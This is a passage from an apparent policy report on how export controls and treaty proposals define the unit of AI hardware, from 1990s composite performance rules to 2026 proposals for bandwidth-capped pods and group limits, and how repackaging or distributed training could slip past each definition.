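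The product as sold is an even less reliable unit. NVIDIA sells the same GPUs in groups of eight and 72, and buyers can combine products from different makers. Cerebras and Amazon plan to use Amazon's Trainium3 chips to process a user's question and Cerebras wafers to generate the answer. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* describes a new input/output module that can connect the wafers to other companies' accelerators over standard networks. The wafers and accelerators would handle each request together, but they might come from different sellers.

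BIS already requires companies that apply to export controlled AI hardware to state the "total aggregated TPP value of each export item", according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. For a B300 rack, this is presumably about 4 million. The total does not decide whether the rack needs a licence, but the requirement shows that exporters can calculate it for a whole rack without much trouble. Three of these racks, or eight CS-4s, would reach the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule on data centres applies.

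### Optical links at the edge of the package

Electrical signals weaken quickly in copper, especially at high speeds. A very fast copper link works well over a few millimetres but poorly beyond a metre or two, which is one reason NVIDIA packs its 72 GPUs so closely together. Light in a glass fibre loses very little strength over the length of a building.

Most optical links in data centres start at a module at the edge of a server or switch, so the signal must first cross a circuit board as electricity. With co-packaged optics, the manufacturer puts the converter between electrical and optical signals inside the package, next to the processor or switch chip. The signal then travels only millimetres as electricity, which saves energy and leaves room for more links.

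Cerebras is working on a more ambitious version with the optics company Ranovus. According to Xie and colleagues, they plan to bond a second wafer, full of optical converters, to the face of the processor wafer. Data could then leave from the whole surface instead of the edge, so external bandwidth could grow with the processor's area. A WSE-3 would need about 6.2 TB/s each way, roughly 40 times what it has now, to match a B300's ratio of external bandwidth to 16-bit computing speed.

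The engineering is difficult because optical parts are sensitive to temperature, and these would sit directly against a processor that uses about 25 kilowatts. Each fibre also has to line up precisely with its converter. Cerebras says it doesn't need the extra bandwidth for answering users' questions and is developing the technology for scientific computing.

If optical links become cheap, they will weaken both natural boundaries in today's hardware. More bandwidth would cross the edge of the package, and bandwidth would no longer have to drop at the edge of the rack. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so a signal would take only about 100 nanoseconds longer to reach a package 20 metres away than one next door, not counting switches. A scale-up domain could then fill a large part of a data centre, and a limit that treated each domain as one unit would apply to thousands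 of packages at once.

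## How older rules added processors into one computer

When parallel computers became common in the 1990s, export officials first had to decide when many linked processors count as one machine. From August 1991 until April 2006, the United States rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which combined the performance of all a machine's processors into one number, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers above a certain CTP fell under entry 4A003 of the control list.

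### Composite Theoretical Performance

The October 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer part of the Export Administration Regulations' control list, sets out the calculation in a technical note. The note calls each processing unit a "computing element", and one chip or board can contain several.

The exporter first works out how many operations per second each element can do, then multiplies that rate by a factor for the length of the numbers:

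L = 1/3 + (bit length)/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. An element that runs twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64 scores a third higher at 32 bits. Under TPP, the two scores would be equal. The result is the element's theoretical performance, TP.

Finally, the exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counts in full. The others have a weight, C, that depends on how they are connected:

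- **Shared memory:** the weight is 0.75 for every element after the first.
- **Separate memories joined by data channels:** the weight is 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. If an element's channels carry less than 20 megabytes per second (MB/s) in total, its weight falls in proportion.
- **Local networks, ordinary input/output equipment or links that work through software:** the exporter doesn't add the elements together at all.

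The falling weights imply that the hundredth processor adds less useful speed than the second, presumably because large groups lose more time to communication.

Take 20 elements with a TP of 40 MTOPS each, or 800 in all:

| How the elements are joined | Weight | CTP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 0.75 | 610 |
| Channels with 20 MB/s or more per element | 0.75 | 610 |
| Channels with 10 MB/s per element | 0.375 | 325 |
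| Local network | Not added | 40 |

Between 0 and 20 MB/s, doubling the speed of the links raises the rating, but no single speed turns separate machines into one computer. The 2022 limit on chips was instead a fixed cutoff at 600 GB/s.

The gradual part of the formula mattered less as hardware improved. Elements above 50 MTOPS kept the full 0.75 for the second to twelfth places, however slow their channels were, and link speed beyond 20 MB/s made no difference. One 800-gigabit network port today runs at 5,000 times that speed in each direction, but it would add nothing under the CTP rules because it belongs to a network.

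The note says elements share memory if they "access a common segment of solid state memory". NVIDIA's 72-package racks seem to meet this definition, since every GPU can read the others' memory. The whole rack would therefore probably have counted as one computer under CTP.

### Limits on the links themselves

The 2001 rules also controlled some links directly. One paragraph of the Export Administration Regulations covered processor chips with more than one bus or serial port "for external interconnection in a parallel processor" if the transfer rate exceeded 2.5 MB/s. A separate paragraph covered fast 32-bit processors, starting at 6,500 MTOPS, so a chip could be controlled for either fast computing or fast links. In 2022, BIS controlled chips only if they had both.

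The paragraph probably said "more than one" because a processor with a single port can connect directly to only one other, while two or more ports allow a chain or a grid. The word "external" excluded connections inside the chip. But like the 2022 rule, the paragraph did not specify whether a link between two dies in one package would be external.

A paragraph of 4A003 covered equipment specially designed to join whole digital computers ("external interconnection") at more than 1.25 GB/s. A note exempted internal equipment such as buses and backplanes, which are boards or panels that connect the other boards plugged into them. It also exempted passive equipment, such as plain cables, and the controllers that connect a computer to a network. Another entry, 4A994, imposed less strict controls and had the same exemptions, but started at 80 MB/s.

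The control on linking equipment therefore depended on what counted as one computer. Each NVIDIA Blackwell package has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, 720 times the old limit. The control would have covered the NVLink switches in a rack if each server tray counted as a computer, because the switches would then connect separate computers. If the whole rack counted as one computer, the switches would have been internal equipment and exempt. A manufacturer could thus have avoided the control on links by describing the rack as one computer, though that larger computer would have had a higher CTP.

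### Boards that customers join later

A seller can easily avoid a limit on complete computers by shipping the boards separately. Another paragraph of 4A003 therefore covered "electronic assemblies" designed or modified so that customers could combine them into a machine above the CTP limit. It applied even when each board on its own was well below that limit.

A note exempted boards made for a product whose largest version stayed within the limit. Suppose each board has a TP of 1,000 MTOPS and the boards share memory. In 2001, the limit for a computer was 6,500 MTOPS:

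- A product with up to eight boards has a CTP of at most 1,000 + 7 × 750 = 6,250, so its boards are exempt.
- A product with up to 16 boards can reach 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250, so the paragraph covers even a single board.

The Export Administration Regulations also had a cruder test in 4A994. It covered loose boards that could work together in groups of 16 or more elements, or whose channels to other processors exceeded 40 MB/s in total.

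Under CSET's reading of 3A090, buyers could get around the rule by ordering packages loose. Rating each part by the largest machine it can join, as the older approach did, would close that gap. A loose Rubin package would then count as part of a 72-package rack, even if the buyer said it was for an eight-package server.

This approach was weak because it applied only to boards that the maker had designed or modified for this purpose. Ordinary servers did not meet that condition, even though a customer could connect hundreds of them.

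### Why BIS replaced CTP

The limit for computers was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and had risen more than 700-fold, to 190,000 MTOPS, by early 2006. Raising the limit could keep ordinary computers outside the controls, but it could not correct how CTP ranked them.

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change in December 2005. BIS explained that CTP overrated machines made from cheap, widely available microprocessors relative to specialised vector supercomputers, which mattered more for national security. Counting operations on short numbers could double the apparent scientific performance of the cheaper machines.

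CTP had also become hard to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and that even experts had trouble agreeing on the result. While CTP was in use, processors that had once required several chips shrank to one, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one die.

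Since 1999, people had suggested replacements for CTP, from a simple count of processors to more complicated measures that included the bandwidth of the memory or of the links between processors. BIS rejected all of them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data than CTP did. A new limit that weights each link by its speed would face the same objection, though exporters already have to report interconnect bandwidth for some sales to China.

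### Adjusted Peak Performance

APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Its formula is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The 2006 limit for computers was 0.75 WT.

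The weights no longer depend on the links, and a processor counts either at its full weight or not at all. Under the guide, exporters must add up every processor in the computer "independent of how they are packaged", so whether a processor takes up several chips or part of one doesn't matter. This settles how to treat dies and packages, but not which processors belong to the computer.

APP kept the old exemption for networks. Under the guide's interpretation, exporters add up machines joined by proprietary high-performance networks, such as SGI's NUMAlink, but not those joined by common industry-standard networks, such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. The first two systems below use processors of the same speed, at 0.00156 WT each, and the third uses slightly faster ones.

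| System | Processors | Network | Processors that count | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor servers | 4,096 | Ethernet | 4 | 0.006 WT |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | Proprietary | 4,096 | 6.4 WT |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | NUMAlink within groups of 512, InfiniBand and Ethernet between them | 512 | 0.98 WT |

The Cray's rating is 1,024 times the cluster's. Its network made it better at tasks in which processors constantly exchange data, but it was hardly 1,024 times better at work that needs little communication.

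The Altix was above the limit because of the size of its processor groups. Each processor scores 0.00192 WT, so a group of 390 scores 0.749, just under the limit. If SGI had built the same 10,240 processors into groups of at most 390, the system would have been below the limit, even though all the processors counted together would have scored 19.7 WT.

Under this approach, the count for today's hardware would depend more on the type of network than on its speed. NVLink is proprietary, so all 72 GPU packages in a Blackwell rack would count together. If a manufacturer connected the same server trays with equally fast Ethernet, only the four GPU packages within a tray would count together.

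APP also has little to do with AI performance. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, whatever its TPP. BIS still uses APP for other computers. As of August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Export Administration Regulations required applicants to state it for computers in the computer category.

### Clusters built after sale

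The network exemption let buyers assemble powerful systems from machines that were individually below the limit. The four-processor servers in the table are rated at 0.00624 WT each, so 121 of them would exceed 0.75 WT if exporters had to count them together. Because the rule rated each server separately, an exporter could sell thousands of them without changing the rating.

By 2006, people were already building clusters from ordinary hardware on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave their growth as one reason for reviewing its controls. It also cited Chinese clusters on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, as evidence that such computing power was already available abroad.

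BIS responded by relaxing the controls. Every computer below the old limit was also below the new one, as were some that had been above the old limit. BIS expected license applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90%, a drop of only six over six months.

The government based the new limit partly on what it could control. It had some chance of controlling vector machines and proprietary networks, which only a few companies made, but little chance of stopping people from connecting ordinary servers into clusters. Today's leading AI processors also come from a few companies, so limiting them is more practical than limiting the microprocessors in those clusters was. That advantage would shrink if buyers could do the same work with many weaker chips that are easy to obtain.

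BIS had other ways to deal with changes after a sale. Buyers in certain countries had to sign a security plan for a high-performance computer or for parts to upgrade an existing machine. But these plans did not cover servers that never needed a licence.

The guide also covered computers that the manufacturer could speed up later for a fee. Exporters had to rate such a machine by its performance when shipped and recalculate if the manufacturer unlocked more. The 2022 chip rule was stricter about links because it counted any bandwidth that a chip was "programmable to have".

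### A supercomputer defined by volume

In October 2022, BIS introduced another way to decide which processors belong together. It defined a supercomputer as a computing system with at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64 bits) or 200 petaflops at single precision (32 bits), within 41,600 cubic feet or less. Exporters need a licence for many chips and computers outside 3A090 if they know the items are for a supercomputer in China.

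The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, enough for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, packed without aisles. The double-precision limit therefore works out at 0.25 petaflops per rack. The definition sets no minimum link speed. It seems to use physical closeness instead, which made sense when processors had to be near one another to exchange data quickly.

Racks have become much denser. Suppose a rack has 72 packages, each with 40 teraflops at double precision and 80 at single precision (round figures, roughly those of the first Blackwell GPUs). The rack has 2.9 petaflops at double precision and 5.8 at single precision, so 35 of these racks would reach both limits in less than a tenth of the permitted space.

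The volume limit therefore rarely excludes a new system housed in one hall. Almost any large AI cluster qualifies if its processors can do enough 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. A system that could do only 16-bit and shorter calculations would never qualify, however useful it was for AI.

Spreading the racks out is more effective. Suppose an operator puts 60 of them in three distant buildings, with 20 in each:

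| | Double precision | Single precision | Supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building | 58 petaflops | 115 petaflops | No |
| All three together | 173 petaflops | 346 petaflops | Only if they fit within 41,600 cubic feet |

Fast optical links between the buildings would not change the result, although the racks might work together on one task.

But the definition doesn't specify the shape of the space. The 60 racks take up only about 6,200 cubic feet, which leaves about 35,000 for connecting the buildings. An official could, in theory, draw a space that fits closely around the racks and joins the buildings through imaginary corridors 10 feet wide, 10 feet high and about 350 feet long in total. BIS lets the space include gaps between racks and adjacent floors of a building, but a court would probably not accept the corridors. If they don't count, a developer who can tolerate slower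 communication between buildings can avoid the definition by building several smaller sites.

### Adding up TPP in licence applications

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a much simpler sum. Applicants had to state the total TPP of each item of AI hardware, which they calculated under the Export Administration Regulations by adding up the TPP of each integrated circuit. BIS planned to give some countries a total allowance of TPP, so it needed to know how much each licence would use.

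Total TPP has no weights for memory or links, and it doesn't depend on how the buyer will connect the chips. It also doesn't depend on where a circuit ends, as long as the exporter includes all the processing units. An order for 1,000 B300s has a total TPP of 56 million whether the exporter counts 1,000 packages or 2,000 dies.

But a company had to report the total only for controlled hardware, so chips that were each below the 3A090 thresholds did not count toward it.

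The Commerce Department gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but left its text in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted that the department still only planned to formally rescind the rule. The instruction to add up TPP was still in the published regulations in August 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule probably removed the instruction, because it rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule's changes and amends the part of the regulations that contained the instruction.

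The November rule's own total, 12 million TPP for data centres, also applies after a sale. If a data centre outside the United States later begins to provide that much computing power to companies based in China or the other listed countries, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

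## Ways to write a limit that survives repackaging

A limit survives repackaging if a manufacturer can't escape it by putting the same dies into larger or smaller packages. Future export rules, treaties and built-in hardware limits could define their unit in at least five ways, some of which don't require defining a chip.

Three products make useful test cases. NVIDIA's two-die B300 package has a TPP of 56,000, a rack of 72 B300s has about 4 million, and Cerebras's WSE-3 wafer has about 250,000.

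### A die, a package or a board

The most familiar rule caps the computing speed or external bandwidth of each die, package or board. A B300 is two units if the rule counts dies and one if it counts packages. The WSE-3 is one unit either way. A B300 rack has 144 dies, 72 packages and 36 boards with two GPUs each.

Manufacturers decide how much silicon goes into each of these objects, so they can change what a limit allows. Under a treaty that lets a country buy 72 packages, it could buy one B300 rack, with a combined TPP of 4 million, or 72 WSE-3s, with a combined TPP of 18 million. If NVIDIA moves to packages with four dies, 72 of its packages will hold twice as many dies as they do now.

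A regulator could keep repackaging from changing the count by counting silicon area instead of objects. A lithography tool can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, so each 850 square millimetres of advanced logic could count as one unit. A B300 would then be about 1.9 units, a rack about 136 and a WSE-3 about 54. But a square millimetre of a B300 has more than six times the TPP of a square millimetre of a WSE-3, and TPP per square millimetre rises with each generation, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the allowance. Counting silicon also doesn't help with a bandwidth cap, which has to apply to traffic across a specific boundary.

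### Everything joined by fast links

Under a link-speed rule, all machines joined by links faster than a set rate count as one unit. The United States came close to adopting one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and more than 100 gigabits per second of networking (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In September 2024, BIS proposed that companies report such clusters every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). Its proposed definition covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

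"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count together even if A and C have no direct link.

Under this definition, it mostly doesn't matter where a chip ends. The link between a B300's dies carries about 40,000 gigabits per second each way, NVLink carries 7,200, and an 800-gigabit network port carries 800. All three exceed the threshold of 300, so both dies belong to the same unit as the rest of the rack, and usually the rest of the data centre. The maker could put one die or four in each package without changing the unit's total.

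The wafer is harder to classify. A WSE-3 has twelve network ports of 100 gigabits per second each. If the threshold applies to each link, none is fast enough to join two wafers. If it applies to the total, the wafer's 1,200 gigabits per second is well above it. About 6,400 WSE-3s would have 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, so the treatment of a very large cluster could depend on which reading applies. A company could also replace one 800-gigabit link with eight 100-gigabit links, so the rule has to add up parallel links.

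A regulator could make each rack a separate unit by setting the threshold between 800 and 7,200 gigabits per second. That would work only as long as links between racks are slower than links inside them. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) expects optical links to allow scale-up domains of more than 1,152 GPUs, the equivalent of 16 of today's racks. One unit would then be 16 times as large without any change to the rule. A limit on computing speed per unit would become much stricter, while a cap on each unit's external bandwidth would no longer cover traffic between racks in the same unit.

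The rule's main weakness is that developers can train models over slower links. In the earlier example, each group of 128 GPUs training Llama 3 needed an average of 2.6 GB/s if the groups combined their results every 100 steps. That is about 21 gigabits per second, far below both US thresholds. A developer could keep each cluster below 10^20 operations per second and connect several of them over links of this speed without having to report any of them.

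BIS could have lowered the threshold in response, since it said it expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced. But a low threshold also treats machines that barely work together as one unit. A single 400-gigabit-per-second line between two sites with 40,000 GPUs each would make them one unit, although it provides only about 1.25 MB/s for each GPU at a site. This does little harm in a reporting rule, where the company files one report instead of two, but it would matter much more in a rule that banned units above a certain size.

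### Bandwidth relative to computing speed

A ratio rule caps each unit's external bandwidth in proportion to its computing speed. The table gives the ratio for the three test products and for a single B300 die. The ratios count bandwidth in one direction and leave out memory and PCIe.

| Unit | External bandwidth | TPP | GB/s per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 die | 5,450 GB/s | 28,000 | 195 |
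| B300 package | 900 GB/s | 56,000 | 16 |
| B300 rack | 7,200 GB/s | About 4 million | 1.8 |
| WSE-3 | 150 GB/s | 250,000 | 0.6 |

Under a ratio limit, the choice of boundary still matters a great deal. Counting by die gives a ratio twelve times as high as counting by package, because the link between the two dies then counts as external. But a ratio does change how larger units are treated, because a unit's allowance grows with its computing speed.

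The table compares the two rules using the earlier example, in which dies that each perform 10^15 operations per second split every layer of a model among them. The fixed cap allows each unit 100 GB/s each way, and the ratio allows 100 GB/s each way for each die in the unit, so the two rules are identical for single dies. The work done is given as the equivalent number of dies running at full speed, assuming the dies never wait unnecessarily.

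| Dies per unit | Eight dies in all: fixed cap | Eight dies in all: ratio | Eight units in all: fixed cap | Eight units in all: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 8 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 22.5 |

For example, eight two-die units contain 16 dies, and each unit needs 285 GB/s to run at full speed. The fixed cap allows each unit 100 GB/s, so the dies run at 35% speed and do the work of 5.6 full-speed dies. The ratio allows each unit 200 GB/s, so they run at 70% speed and do the work of 11.2.

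When the number of units is fixed, the fixed cap keeps total output the same however many dies the maker puts in each unit, while the ratio lets total output grow with the number of dies because each die still runs at 70% of full speed. When the number of dies is fixed, both rules reward merging, but the ratio does so sooner. For traffic of this kind, a ratio therefore protects less well against repackaging, even though it adjusts to the size of the unit.

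A limit on the ratio also favours powerful processors, because it lets a designer who doubles a chip's speed double its links too. Very large processors already have low ratios because their external connections have to fit along the edge of the die. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* adds that HBM takes up much of that edge. The WSE-3 has the lowest ratio in the table, so the most powerful single processor would rank as the least worrying under a rule based only on the ratio.

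This is correct in one respect, because the wafer is worse than a B300 at sharing work with its neighbours. A regulator who cares only about how well chips combine might accept the result. But a designer could still lower the ratio by adding a mode that computes with shorter numbers. The B300's 4-bit mode raises its TPP and so lowers its ratio from 25 to 16, even if the buyer always trains at 8 bits.

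### A bandwidth cap with a ceiling inside

A joint limit requires a unit to stay below both a cap on its external bandwidth and a cap on the computing speed or memory inside it. The 2022 US rule also had two thresholds, but a chip could avoid the rule by staying below either one. Under a joint limit, merging dies to keep traffic inside the unit brings it closer to the speed or memory cap, and splitting them up sends more traffic across the unit's boundary, where the bandwidth cap applies.

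The most detailed published example is the 128-chip group with a slow outside link that Scher and Thiergart propose and call a pod. They worked out the numbers from Llama 3 as follows:

- **Size:** a pod has 128 H100s, because Meta used groups of that size for most of the training. They also expect a pod this big to answer users' questions efficiently.
- **Bandwidth for text:** 16 GPUs running the model can read about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 GPUs can read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, this takes 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s).
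- **Bandwidth for training:** each pod needs about 13 MB/s, even with the compressed, infrequent exchanges described earlier.
- **Limit:** 125 KB/s each way, or 1 megabit per second. This is enough for text but would make training about 100 times slower.

The paper also analyzes pipeline parallelism between pods. For a model with a hidden width of 5,000, the link could carry the activations for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if a developer compressed the activations 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

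The proposal counts chips, so repackaging could change how much computing power it allows unless it also defines "chip". A pod of 128 H100s has a TPP of about 2 million, but a pod of 128 B300s would have more than 7 million and one of 128 WSE-3s about 32 million. A regulator could instead cap each pod's TPP at 2 million, which would allow 36 B300 packages or eight WSE-3s per pod. A rack of 72 B300 packages would be at twice the ceiling, so its operator would have to divide it into two pods and cut the traffic between them from NVLink speed to 125 KB/s.

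The ceiling also limits what a pod can do alone. At the speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to do 10^24 operations and more than six years to do 10^25. Llama 3's largest model took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train.

Slow links would hinder training much less if most of the work became text generation, a possibility Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. A model can learn from text that other copies of it have written, and in reinforcement learning it learns from its own graded attempts. Many pods could generate such text and send it over their slow links to a single group of chips that did the learning.

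Under this plan, however, the pods that generate text need the latest version of the model. A copy of Llama's largest model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and sending it over the slow link would take 75 days. The cap would therefore still slow down any method that depends on frequent updates.

A speed limit would also slow honest operators when they load models. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows normal speeds, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a full copy of the model would transfer in about 16 seconds, so every pod could get a new version every two days. Exchanging gradients this way looks less promising, because a Llama pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between openings. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, 1,000 steps between exchanges already made the model noticeably worse. Inspectors would still need to control what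 passes through each opening, as well as how often one occurs.

A cap this low would also hinder some harmless uses. Images and video take far more bandwidth than text, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

### The whole connected group

A group limit applies to the total computing speed or memory of chips that are connected, kept in one place or used together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of limit in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Countries would have to keep every group above the threshold in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

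The unit of measurement is the H100-equivalent, which has a TPP of 15,824. The threshold is more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as a group if they meet any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between separate servers is more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Their owners have networked them to work on tasks together.

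The treaty adds up the TPP of all the chips, so it makes no difference how many dies are in each package.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 package | 3.5 | 288 GB | No |
| Four B300s, as in one server tray | 14.2 | 1,150 GB | No |
| Five B300s | 17.7 | 1,440 GB | Yes |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 255 | 20,700 GB | Yes |
| One WSE-3 | 15.8 | 44 GB | No |
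| CS-4 with three faster wafers | 95 | 132 GB | Yes |

The WSE-3 is just below the threshold, and that result depends on the outside estimate of its dense speed. Its memory figure also leaves out the external servers that hold the model during training. The draft doesn't specify whether these count as "accelerator memory". If they do, a wafer with enough of them would exceed the threshold.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own that many. A group of this size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the treaty requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it bans training. They set the bandwidth condition at 25 gigabits per second to exceed the speed of internet connections outside data centres.

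The first condition is useful because it covers three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building even if nobody has connected them. It is less clear whether the 25 gigabits per second in the second condition applies to each link or to the total bandwidth of every server in a network. If it applies to the total, 26 hobbyists with 1-gigabit home connections would exceed it. The comparison with ordinary internet connections suggests the drafters meant individual links.

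A developer could try to get around the limit with many small groups of chips at different addresses. Ten groups of 16 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about 73 days. The memory ceiling is meant to prevent this kind of distributed training, but each group could hold the training state of a model with about 90 billion parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter and before counting activations. Training that model on 1.8 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 operations. If each group processed 400,000 tokens per step and the groups combined their results every 100 steps, each would send about 2 gigabits per second on average, far less than 25 gigabits per second.

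The third condition covers this case on paper, because the groups are working together. The treaty also forbids countries from splitting up chips to avoid the threshold, and owners of small groups from moving them between sites to escape monitoring. But inspectors would first have to find all ten groups, and the third condition, unlike the first two, depends on what people do with the chips rather than on things an inspector can see.

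Other treaty proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence from 10^17 operations per second and ban anything above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* would set these limits at 10^18 and 10^20. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the licensing thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and the bans about 10,000 and 100,000. A single B300 rack would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* but not under *Keep the Future Human*.

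A US bill from 2026 defines the group by land, ownership and electricity. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March, according to Legisletter's *Bill seeks sweeping AI data center freeze* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes other laws. It treats all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control, as one data centre. The moratorium would cover any data centre that developed or ran AI models "at scale". It would also cover any with more than 20 megawatts of power that either could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or had liquid cooling.

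Repackaging a site's chips can't change its power demand much. NVIDIA's figures for Rubin imply about 180 kilowatts per rack, so about 110 racks would reach 20 megawatts. The bill would cover a single rack or wafer only if its use counted as "at scale", which the bill's definition doesn't quantify. The definition also leaves open whether a fibre-optic cable makes two distant sites "connected". If it does, whether they count as one site would depend on common ownership, so two separate companies could train a model together across two sites that the bill would count separately.

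### What inspectors could measure

| Rule | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical unit | Number of packages and their serial numbers | How many dies are inside each package |
| Link speed | Ports, cables and network switches | Radio links and ports that software can speed up |
| Ratio | Speed and bandwidth of a sample chip in a laboratory | Differences between the sample and the installed chips |
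| Joint limit | Chips inside each pod and its one outside link | What passes during high-speed openings |
| Group limit | Chips at declared sites, sales records and power use | Undeclared sites |

An inspector can easily count packages, but to count dies they have to trust a datasheet or use imaging equipment. The silicon-area version of the rule would therefore probably depend on foundry records.

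Scher and Thiergart chose the pod partly because inspectors could check it without seeing a developer's code, data or model. Inspectors could see the position of the switch for the outside link, and security cameras and random visits could confirm that nobody had moved it or added cables. Radio is a more serious problem because a hidden transmitter at 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could carry enough data for distributed training. They therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

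The draft treaty relies on registers. Every 90 days, countries would report the location, type and number of chips in each covered group, along with the links between them. They would also announce transfers of chips at least 14 days in advance. Inspectors could compare the register with what they found, but only at sites they knew about.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site must be before outsiders can no longer find it. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of coolers found on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features from outside. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A larger site could also escape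 notice if its owner took care to hide it.

A treaty threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is hundreds of times below what satellites can reliably find, so investigators would have to rely heavily on sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain untraced. The gap between the threshold and what satellites can find is also likely to grow, because each new generation of chips fits the same computing power into a smaller building.

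Lower limits are harder to enforce even when their definitions are sound. Inspectors already know where a pod or package is, so the joint limit is easier to check than the group limit, but it doesn't cover chips outside the monitored data centres. A treaty could use a group limit to decide which chips need monitoring and a joint limit for the chips inside monitored sites.

### Limits built into the hardware

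A regulator can change what a regulation means after people have bought the hardware. In January 2026, BIS defined interconnect bandwidth so that links within a package didn't count, and nobody had to alter a chip. When circuits limit a chip's links, however, their designer has to choose which wires they measure, and that choice defines the unit for as long as the chip works.

Suppose a limiter in each die holds all its links to a total of 300 GB/s each way. If the maker later joins two such dies, the limiter also restricts the link between them, which in a Blackwell package carries 5,000 GB/s each way, so the pair could not work as one processor. If the designer limits only the links that leave the package, the pair works normally and needs little external bandwidth for traffic between its own dies. Lawyers could argue over which links a written rule covers, but a hardware limiter's coverage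 is fixed once the chip is finished.

The number can also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's "Fixed Set" design, in which chips have fast links only to a preselected group, and a proposal from a BIS request for comment to keep communication outside an approved pod below 1 GB/s. If that limit applies to each chip, a pod of 128 chips has 128 GB/s in total, almost exactly what Scher and Thiergart calculated for ordinary training. If it applies to the whole pod, it is still about 76 times the 13 MB/s they estimate for newer methods. A regulator who realised this later could lower the limit for new chips, but chips already sold would keep the old one.

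A limit based on today's two-die packages could be out of date before it took effect, because on-chip controls would take years to develop and spread. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security for these controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds another four years before enough chips have them. If the work started now, most chips would have the controls between about 2032 and 2034.

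One advantage of a fixed limit is that a government can't easily undo it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a country could drop limits based on network equipment as soon as it left the treaty, much as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. To escape a limit built into the silicon, it would have to tamper with the chips or make new ones. They suggest that an agreement meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than limits based on network equipment.

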